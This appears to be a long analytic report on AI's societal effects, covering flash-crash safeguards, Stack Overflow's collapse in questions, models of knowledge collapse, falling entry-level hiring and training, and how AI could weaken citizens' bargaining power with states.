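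In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, head of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 governments about those models and stressed cybersecurity risks, according to *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability, FSB head* (Roland, 2026). He also warned about borrowing and high valuations, but those concern how investors finance AI companies rather than how AI trades.

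### Halts, cancelled trades and what they miss

Regulators announced a review of the Flash Crash the afternoon it happened. They published preliminary findings 12 days later and a full report within five months. The charges against Sarao took nearly five years, and Hagens Berman, a law firm, says that a whistleblower it represented prompted them. The transaction records that Kirilenko and colleagues used couldn't have exposed him, because the records left out orders that never led to a trade, and spoofing consists of placing such orders.

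After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, so a sale at half that price still stood. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that this left many trades in place.

Regulators and exchanges also introduced new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a large price change. Under the trial described in PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, trading in any S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Such a rule wouldn't respond to a 10% fall spread over a month, a gradual loss of liquidity, or programs that slowly learned to trade less aggressively. The growing use of similar models might not show in prices until those models all sold at once.

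A short trading pause was enough to stop the 2010 crash because the crash had destroyed very little. The intermediaries still had their money, staff and computers, and the companies whose shares had fallen were worth about as much as before. Once traders expected others to buy, they could return to the market within seconds, so there was hardly any hysteresis (persistence of an effect after its cause is gone).

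Record-keeping is the easiest safeguard for other markets to copy. A competition authority could require sellers to log which pricing program set each price and what data it used, just as exchanges log the account behind each trade. Trading halts are harder to copy. A five-second halt cost investors almost nothing, but if a tribunal stopped accepting claims for a month, dismissed workers would be left waiting for money they may need for rent.

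Cancelling decisions is even harder outside financial markets. An exchange can return the shares to one side and the money to the other, but an employer who wrongly rejected an applicant can't give back the months that person spent looking for work. The price at 2:40 that afternoon also gave the exchanges an obvious standard for deciding which trades to cancel. A court that wanted to refund tenants for rents set by software would first have to work out what they would have paid in a competitive market.

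## Stack Overflow and the supply of freely shared answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer strangers' questions for free. Its records are almost as open to the public as an exchange's are to a regulator, and anyone can look up how many questions people posted in a given month. But nobody can halt activity there the way a regulator can halt trading, or order people to come back, so early and accurate counts could not lead to that kind of intervention.

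### Why anyone answers

A programmer who fixes a rare bug benefits mostly from having her own system work again. Writing up the solution takes extra time and helps strangers. Many programmers do it anyway, some because Stack Overflow awards reputation points and badges that can impress employers, and some because they feel they owe something to a community that once helped them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) cites a long line of research on such motives. Most of these rewards depend on people reading the answer, since an unread answer earns no points and little gratitude.

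Askers need answerers as much as answerers need askers, so a busy site and an empty one are both equilibria. Suppose a good answer is worth $20 to a programmer, and she would pay $5 to avoid the effort of writing a clear question. Posting is worthwhile if her chance of a good answer is above 25%. Once a chatbot solves most of her problem, an answer from the site adds only $6 in value. She now needs a chance above 83%, and stops posting even though the site is as good as ever. Answerers then have fewer questions to answer and some leave, which lowers the chance of an answer for everyone who still asks.

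Stack Overflow's answers are a public good, since anyone can read one without using it up. PPC Land (2026) counts roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers in the archive. Beginners learn from the answers, search engines send people to them, and AI companies train models on them.

### The first measurements

By July 2023, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs had published an estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). They compared the site with four similar ones where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese site, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics.

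Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. The revised study, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), estimates that posts fell 15% relative to the comparison sites on average over the period, and 25% by its end. These are probably underestimates, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT too. Using a different method, Burtch and colleagues found a drop of roughly 20% within 15 weeks in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that they found no effect on Reddit, where people come to talk as well as to get answers.

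Better models soon became available in Russia and China, and models also became capable at mathematics, so researchers had no unaffected sites left for comparison. They could still count the questions, but they had lost their best way to estimate how much of the decline was due to AI.

| Year | New questions | Change on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,184,000 | – |
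| 2022 | 1,336,000 | – |
| 2023 | 789,000 | down 41% |
| 2024 | 399,000 | down 49% |
| 2025 | 109,000 | down 73% |

People asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 109,120 in the month of ChatGPT's release, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). These totals come from PPC Land. They vary with the date of the query and leave out deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably even steeper.

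The decline sped up over time, as one would expect if losing askers drove away answerers and vice versa. Better AI would also speed up the decline, but a rough calculation suggests that growth in the number of AI users can't explain it alone. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, so the share not using them fell from 56% to 21%, or by about 62%. Even if AI users never asked anything and everyone else asked as often as before, questions would have fallen by only about 62%, but they fell by 86%. Either AI users came to need the site much less as the tools improved, or people without AI were leaving as well.

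### Moderation, duplicates and easy questions

Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT. Monthly questions peaked in March 2014 and had nearly halved by November 2022. Many programmers blame strict moderation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes newcomers struggling to post a question that moderators wouldn't immediately close, and PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or given unexplained downvotes.

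Moderation explains the slow decline better than the sudden one. Weekly posts fell by about 7,000 a year from 2016 to 2022, and then by 20,000 in six months. But moderation and chatbots probably reinforced each other's effects. People put up with a rude reception while they had nowhere else to ask, and chatbots gave them an alternative that didn't close their questions as duplicates.

Early evidence suggests that some of the questions Stack Overflow lost were worth having. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that readers' votes on posts hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, and duplicates make up only about 3% of posts. Users who had posted before cut back more than first-time users did. Experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues link to the smaller audience an answer could now reach.

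Later data do show a shift towards harder questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Han and colleagues conclude that AI has spared the more complex knowledge.

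But those are shares of a much smaller total. If the whole site followed the Python pattern, people asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%. The number of unusual questions rose at first. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Li and Sharma found a 3.9% increase in questions combining topics in new ways after ChatGPT's launch, or about 1,700 more a month. By September 2026 the whole site was receiving fewer questions a month than that increase.

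### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's decline is much smaller and was harder to see. Pew Research Center cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, showing that people viewed about 8% fewer pages in 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Visits had seemed to be holding up until the foundation investigated a spike in traffic from Brazil. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the visitors were bots designed to pass as people, and the fall appeared only after the foundation improved its bot detection.

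Wikipedia's decline in page views isn't directly comparable to Stack Overflow's decline in questions, because the first measures reading and the second measures writing. Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation has warned, according to Dataconomy, that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. Still, Wikipedia's editors may be less vulnerable than Stack Overflow's answerers, because an editor can improve an article without waiting for someone to ask a question.

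### When general knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what could happen if this continued across society. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but they ignore that benefit because it goes to others. The better AI's advice about the particular case, the less people study, and the less they add to a stock of general knowledge that gradually goes out of date.

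Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community knows the truth. If I people pool what they learn, each puts in effort e, and k is the amount that a unit of effort contributes, the next generation's stock X′ follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + kIe) + s,

where s is the speed at which knowledge goes out of date. When X is small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X². If X halves, people need only a quarter of the effort to maintain what is left.

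But they also have less reason to study, since knowing your own case is of little use if you don't understand the disease. The result depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. If X halves, an elasticity of 2 halves their effort, which is still more than enough for knowledge to recover. An elasticity of 6 cuts their effort to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is above 4, the model has a tipping point, and general knowledge disappears whatever the starting point if the AI is accurate enough. If it is below 4, knowledge never collapses at any fixed accuracy, but more accurate AI still reduces it, and beyond some level of accuracy people end up worse off.

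The paper derives the figure of 4 from its assumptions and doesn't show which real professions are above it. Doctors, who must complete years of training, can't cut their effort very far. Programmers don't need a licence, so their effort is probably more elastic.

Stack Overflow fits the model only partly. Much of what ChatGPT tells programmers is general knowledge, which AI doesn't supply in the model's basic version. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge, some remains even in the collapsed state. AI is already making new discoveries, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in mathematics, so a complete disappearance of general knowledge looks unlikely. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model also leaves out overlapping generations, and with them the older people who pass on what they know. Kallel accepts in *The tragedy of the cognitive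 commons* (2026) that private use of AI can harm shared knowledge but concludes that catastrophe isn't guaranteed, and the evidence supports this more modest claim.

The most direct remedy in the model is to make AI less accurate. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes temporarily banning AI agents that give personalised advice so that knowledge can be rebuilt, then permanently capping their accuracy. Patients would get deliberately worse medical advice immediately, while the benefit would come later and depend on whether the model is right, which nobody has tested on real data.

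Better sharing, by contrast, always makes people better off in the model, although in a large community each tenfold increase in the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the accuracy that society can tolerate by only about the same amount. Who does the pooling may also matter, as Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. People can also help by checking answers. In the model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), people copy from AI but work a problem out for themselves when the copied answer fails, which allows AI to leave them better off overall.

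### An agent for each user

Programmers increasingly send AI agents to do the work, and those agents could share what they find. Stack Overflow has launched a test version of a knowledge exchange for them. An experiment by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gives some idea of how agents behave when they serve different people but depend on something in common. It compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome, were:

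| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to communicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A budget for running AI jobs | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the budget test, teams that couldn't communicate managed only 7%. Agents were also less likely to act in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four but only 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. When they added a lead agent told to create the most value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the teams' success from 71% to 95%.

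These failures don't carry over directly to shared knowledge, because using an answer doesn't deplete it the way spending depletes a budget. The clinic result is a closer comparison. Opus 5 agents that shared patient notes but couldn't message each other succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69.5% for agents that could do both. A shared written record can apparently be more useful than a lot of conversation. But someone has to make the agents write useful things in it, and companies may not want their agents to publish solutions that reveal confidential code.

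### Counted from the start, and still falling

The counts were public throughout, and the first causal estimate appeared within eight months. Stack Overflow had already banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release. The ban protected the quality of the record but gave nobody a new reason to contribute. In 2024 the company made a deal to supply data to OpenAI, and it has since concentrated on selling knowledge tools to businesses. In a reply quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), an executive argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with its disappearance. That is fair for the existing archive, but the archive doesn't cover newly released software.

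Better measurement couldn't have helped much, because each programmer who left was making a sensible choice. A programmer who returned alone would wait longer for an answer than with a chatbot, and would hardly share in the benefit to future readers. The decline is also hard to reverse, an effect known as hysteresis. Even if chatbots vanished, most of the people who used to answer questions would already have left the site.

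### How a loss would show

Programmers get answers faster now, and that gain may outweigh everything the site has lost. But the next person with the same question can't read their private conversations with AI. KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their agents the same question and get five slightly different answers. On Stack Overflow they would have found one dated answer, perhaps with a comment warning that it no longer worked in version 3.

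*Coding Alone?* finds that on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, the link between how much a person produces and how much they take part in public exchange has weakened. This gives some reason to doubt that the discussion on Stack Overflow simply moved elsewhere. Exchanges across projects and with new people declined less.

Researchers could look for evidence of a real loss by testing the same AI model on two programming tools, one released in 2018 and the other in 2025, using problems that the tools' manuals don't cover. The tools would need equally good manuals and similar amounts of public code. If the model did worse on the newer tool, the missing public answers would be a likely reason. If it did equally well, models are probably learning enough from manuals, code and their own experiments. It would also help to know how often people separately solve the same undocumented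 problem. Stack Overflow used to show this repetition by marking duplicate questions, but the records are now mostly in private chats, where only the AI companies could count the repeats.

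## Entry-level jobs and the training of future experts

Much of what experts know isn't written down in manuals or on websites. Economists call it tacit knowledge, skill that people can't fully put into words and so pass on mostly by working together. A junior lawyer, for example, learns which clauses cause trouble by drafting contracts that a partner then corrects. The value of beginners' routine work has largely covered the cost of training them, and AI can now do much of that work.

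### How beginners pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a competitor can hire the worker once trained. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, explains how professions have funded training anyway. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts, which pays for the associate's salary and training.

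Suppose a junior's routine work is worth $130,000 a year. The firm pays the junior $80,000 and spends $40,000 worth of a senior's time on teaching, so it gains $10,000 a year even if every trainee later leaves. If AI then does half of the routine work for almost nothing, the junior's remaining work is worth $65,000, and the firm loses $55,000 a year until the junior can do something harder. It can't count on recovering the loss later, because competitors will bid up the pay of anyone it has trained.

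Before AI, training juniors paid for itself whatever other firms did. With AI, each firm would rather hire seniors trained elsewhere, and if every firm does that, no new seniors are trained. Juniors could make training worthwhile for firms again by accepting $25,000 instead of $80,000, but few could live on that, and banks don't lend against skills a borrower hasn't learned yet.

Garicano and Luis Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. They compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a beginner who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as the beginner, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

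A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose that output is proportional to skill, and that trainees give the firm everything they produce but can leave at any time. The firm has to hold back some of its knowledge, or they would leave early. With an interest rate r and T years of training left, it can have taught them at most a share e^(−rT) of an expert's skill. Its profit from the whole training period, in today's money, is

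T × e^(−rT)

times an expert's annual output. This is highest when T = 1/r, or ten years at 10% interest, and the beginner then starts with 1/e of an expert's skill, about 37%. AI that only matches people below that level changes nothing. If AI matches someone half as productive as an expert, the firm has to bring beginners up to 50% straight away, and training shrinks to about seven years. As AI gets closer to the expert, the firm has less and less left to teach in exchange for work. At some point the profit no longer covers the cost of recruiting a trainee.

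AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which raises the ratio. Rayo describes a race between these two effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). The result could easily differ between surgery and accounting.

Training can deteriorate even if firms hire as many beginners as before. Ide (2025) shows this with another model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. Suppose ten leading architects each employ ten beginners, and software then lets each architect manage with six. The other 40 beginners find jobs with weaker architects, who can now afford to expand. Output rises at first, but those 40 learn less and later teach less to their own juniors. The opposite happens if the software saves the leading architects so much supervision time that they take on more projects and more beginners. Ide thinks the early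 evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, although nobody has yet tracked where the displaced beginners went.

### A shortage that starts ten years later

Suppose a profession takes in 2,500 people a year, careers last 40 years, and a junior becomes a senior after ten years. It has 25,000 juniors and 75,000 seniors. Then firms halve their intake to 1,250 a year.

| Years since the cut | Juniors | Seniors | Total |
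| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 23,750 | 75,000 | 98,750 |
| 5 | 18,750 | 75,000 | 93,750 |
| 10 | 12,500 | 75,000 | 87,500 |
| 20 | 12,500 | 62,500 | 75,000 |
| 40 | 12,500 | 37,500 | 50,000 |

For ten years the number of seniors doesn't change, because everyone reaching senior level started before the cut. After that, only 1,250 people replace the 2,500 seniors who retire each year, so the number falls by 1,250 a year.

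If firms notice the shortage in year 15 and immediately restore the old intake, they will have lost only 6,250 seniors. But the new recruits need ten years of training, so the number of seniors keeps falling until year 25, when it reaches 56,250. It stays there for 15 years and returns to 75,000 only in year 55. Firms could shorten the gap by persuading seniors to retire later or by hiring from abroad, though hiring from abroad won't help if firms there have made the same cut.

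### American payroll records

The most discussed evidence that firms have begun hiring fewer beginners comes from ADP, a large American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that used ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up a job's tasks.

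Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was steepest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and young workers' employment didn't fall in the same way where AI mainly assists.

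By the simpler measure, the gap has grown by four points since July 2025, when it was 15%. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method, which adjusts for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Comparing the current figure with the 13% would wrongly suggest that the gap grew by six points in about a year. The adjusted estimates still point in the same direction, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that they changed more than the simple ones when the data improved.

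### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, cites two papers which find that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT's release that November. Higher interest rates discourage hiring by making borrowing more expensive. AI was also much weaker in 2022, so its direct effect on hiring is more plausible from 2024 onwards.

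The payroll study's result barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still falls by about 18 points relative to the least exposed. But the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how rate increases affected office jobs. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau used government records to test whether interest rates explain the decline in *You’re (not) Hired* (2026). Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

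Firms also hired too many people during the pandemic, particularly in technology, and later cut back. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018–19 level and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its 2018–19 level, where a simple correction would have ended. The remaining 17 came after November 2022. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms.

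Education is a more serious problem for the study. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates narrows the gap from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves a gap of 8 points, which chance alone could explain. Perhaps something else has hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

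ADP's customers may not be typical of the economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey. The two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was over 20 points in both.

### Firms that actually use AI

Exposure describes what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, avoided this weakness by surveying 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linking their answers to official records of jobs and pay. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. The share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and employers'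 adoption of chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that decline.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, at least for the period it covers. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long programming tasks by themselves. The comparison would also not detect firms that stopped hiring because they expected to adopt AI soon, or because competitors with AI were taking their customers.

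Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026) describes a study of Norway's complete employment records up to March 2025. The study found a slight decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. Norway had the highest share of workers using generative AI in Europe, so a large effect should have appeared there early.

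The mix of occupations across the American workforce remained broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale University reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Martha Gimbel, who led the work, compared the trouble facing some young workers to "lightning strikes" rather than "house fires" in Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025). That may be right about jobs today, but the mix of occupations is a poor test of whether people are still being trained as future experts in a profession. In the example above, that mix would hardly change in the first few years.

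Later American data mostly show the same split by age. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) link exposure to falling employment only among younger workers. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Yet since 2022 unemployment has risen slightly less in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points).

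American firms have probably cut entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is a likely reason for some of the decline since 2024, though how much is far less certain. The cuts may also stay confined to simple work. In an experiment described in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks required judgment and knowledge of the context.

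### Doctors who had got used to AI

People who already have a skill can also lose it if AI does part of the work. The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

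The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Beforehand, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were now missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

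But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, so the patients may have differed. The doctors may also have been busier, since the later period included 1,382 examinations, with and without AI. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided in the earlier period. Randomised trials usually find that AI increases detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would last, or whether a few weeks of practice without AI would reverse it.

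Evidence from a customer-support centre suggests that AI can also help workers build skill. SIEPR summarises a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which an AI assistant helped novice and less skilled agents resolve 30% more problems an hour. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of that improvement when outages forced them to work without it. They had seen good answers and used them in their own conversations, whereas a doctor whose screen marks growths may search less carefully. Whether people lose or gain skill probably depends on which part of the work they still do themselves.

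Neither study followed people who had never learned to work without AI. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which junior radiologists learn from AI's markings. Like seniors who are out of practice, these juniors would tend to miss AI's errors, and AI trained on their approvals would keep making them. Comparing the juniors with their seniors wouldn't reveal the loss of skill, because both groups would tend to miss the same errors.

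### Faster training, or skills that nobody needs

AI might also train people faster, and the Danish records give this some support. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, and that those who moved tended to go into better-paid work. The link was strongest in IT support and absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of education. But some of the movers may have started using chatbots because they were new to the job.

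Firms could also redesign entry-level jobs. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a call-centre career that starts with supervising an AI voice agent, moves on to handling difficult calls and checking quality, and leads to managing operations. Beginners would learn by correcting the AI instead of answering routine calls. Nobody yet knows whether firms will pay for such careers, or whether correcting AI teaches as much as doing the work.

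Faster training wouldn't make up for a much smaller intake. With the halved intake, cutting training from ten years to five would eventually give the profession in the example 43,750 seniors instead of 37,500. Higher productivity could make up for the smaller intake, since 37,500 seniors who each do twice as much work can replace 75,000.

AI may also make some expertise unnecessary, as calculators did with long division. AI is improving so fast that a firm could reasonably bet on this. But people may need expertise to tell when AI's advice is bad. SIEPR describes an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI adviser. Less skilled entrepreneurs had lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without one, because they more often followed generic advice that didn't suit their business. Newer models give better advice, so that result may not hold for long.

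Firms have to decide how many trainees to hire this year without knowing how valuable experts will be in 2036. If AI replaces the people they train, the firms will have wasted money and the trainees will have wasted years of their lives. If firms stop training people and still need experts, the shortage can last for decades.

### Counting beginners

Total employment is a poor early indicator of this kind of shortage because beginners are a small part of it. A year after the cut in the example, the profession's total has fallen by only 1.25%, which looks like an ordinary slow year. If everyone joins at 22, the number of members aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 12.5%. The number of new recruits has fallen by 50%, so counting recruits is the earliest and clearest way to detect the change.

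A measure of entry-level hiring has to count hires rather than track the hiring rate. Tucker found that the hiring rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because those industries now employed fewer of them. If a firm with 100 young employees cuts its hiring from 40 a year to 20, its hiring rate falls from 40% to 20%. Once it has only 50 young employees, the rate is back to 40%, even though the firm still hires only 20 a year.

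Recruitment also falls in every recession, so one bad year is weak evidence. Job advertisements are even more volatile. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July 2026 and 29% in September. Stronger evidence would be several years in which exposed professions recruited fewer beginners while similar but less exposed professions did not, especially if the firms using AI most heavily made the deepest cuts. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* already tracks employment by age and exposure, but it can't show whether beginners still work with the best experts, as Ide's model would require, or how well people perform without AI. Hospitals could measure performance without AI by switching it off for a random sample of examinations, though doctors might miss more growths in those patients.

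The payroll study first appeared in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. If training takes ten years, that leaves time to act before the number of seniors starts to fall. But a firm that responds by training more beginners still bears the cost alone. Silicon Continent suggests that competitors could share the cost, and points to Singapore, where the government refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training in judgment. Using the earlier figures, and assuming a loss of $55,000 a year on each junior for the first three years, keeping the intake at 2,500 would cost about $410 million a year, or roughly $4,100 for each of the profession's 100,000 members.

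## States that no longer need their citizens' taxes, work or obedience

A government that subsidises trainees, as Singapore's does, can expect to get some of the money back in taxes once they become experts. Some social scientists think that much of what states do for people rests on exchanges like this. Rulers need people to pay taxes, work, fight wars and carry out orders, so people can ask for schools, courts and votes in return. If AI met those needs instead, people could lose their bargaining power while keeping all their legal rights. No country has reached that point, so the evidence comes from history, oil states and theory.

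### What rulers got in return for rights

In 1990 the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers ended up with parliaments largely because they wanted to fight wars. Rulers needed money and soldiers, the people who could supply these demanded something in return, and the bargains turned into institutions. The political scientist Margaret Levi had explained in 1988 why even a ruler with an army bargains. Collecting taxes by force is expensive, because officials have to find what people hide. Most people will pay more or less willingly if they believe the government keeps its promises, their neighbours pay too, and cheats face penalties. This is an equilibrium, because a lone taxpayer who cheats risks a fine and a ruler who breaks promises has to hire more collectors.

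The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained the spread of the vote in a similar way in 2000. Suppose an uprising has a 20% chance of success and would cost the rich $1 trillion if it succeeded. Their expected loss is $200 billion, so they would rather make a $100 billion concession to prevent it. But the rich could break a promise of higher spending once the threat had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because voters can enforce it later. If surveillance cut the chance of a successful uprising to 5%, the expected loss would be only $50 billion, and the rich would no longer gain by conceding.

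Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that unrest threatened industrial production. Workers could hurt factory owners by staying home as well as by revolting.

Dependence doesn't explain every extension of rights. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a long campaign, although the government had no new need for their taxes or labour. Other economists trace some reforms to rivalry within the elite, since a politician who is losing under the old rules may gain by letting more people vote.

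### Four needs that may not end together

If AI replaced many workers, income tax revenue would shrink just as more people needed benefits. Carvalho expects governments to turn to taxes on companies and capital, and AI companies to gain influence over how the money is spent. A government with a large AI industry, such as that of the United States, could then collect more than ever while hardly taxing wages, and no longer depend on its citizens' taxes. In a country without such an industry, such as Portugal, the profits might escape local tax, because an AI company's office in a tax haven can charge its local branches for using its software. The government would then be poor and could depend even more on whatever its people could still pay.

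People can also withhold their work. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite research by van Noort suggesting that manufacturing jobs make mass protest more likely and more costly to suppress. Workers' leverage depends on the damage a strike would do, which can far exceed their wages. The people who keep a power grid running earn a tiny share of national income, but a country would come to a halt within hours if they stopped working.

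The need for soldiers has already shrunk once. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer conscripted. But both still relied on volunteers, who can decline to join or refuse to fire on a crowd. Carvalho thinks that with AI and humanoid robots, a country's military power could stop depending on the size, health and skill of its population.

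Finally, rulers need officials and police. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, illustrates how many with East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI agents could watch everybody for a fraction of the cost. Studies by Beraja and colleagues, which Carvalho summarises, found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it. But surveillance didn't save East Germany. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces didn't shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. To rule out such a refusal, a government would also need machines that use force.

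The order in which these needs end could matter a great deal. If AI replaces workers first, they can no longer win by striking, but they can still protest in large numbers, and soldiers can still refuse orders. If surveillance comes first, the police could arrest the organisers of a strike before anyone stopped work, even if the economy still depended on the strikers.

### What oil states show

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Rentier states are the closest thing to a test of the theory, because oil revenue can end a government's need for taxpayers while having much less effect on its need for police and officials.

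In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend freely, which weakens demands for a say in government; they can afford more internal security; and oil wealth doesn't move people into the industrial and office jobs that help them organise.

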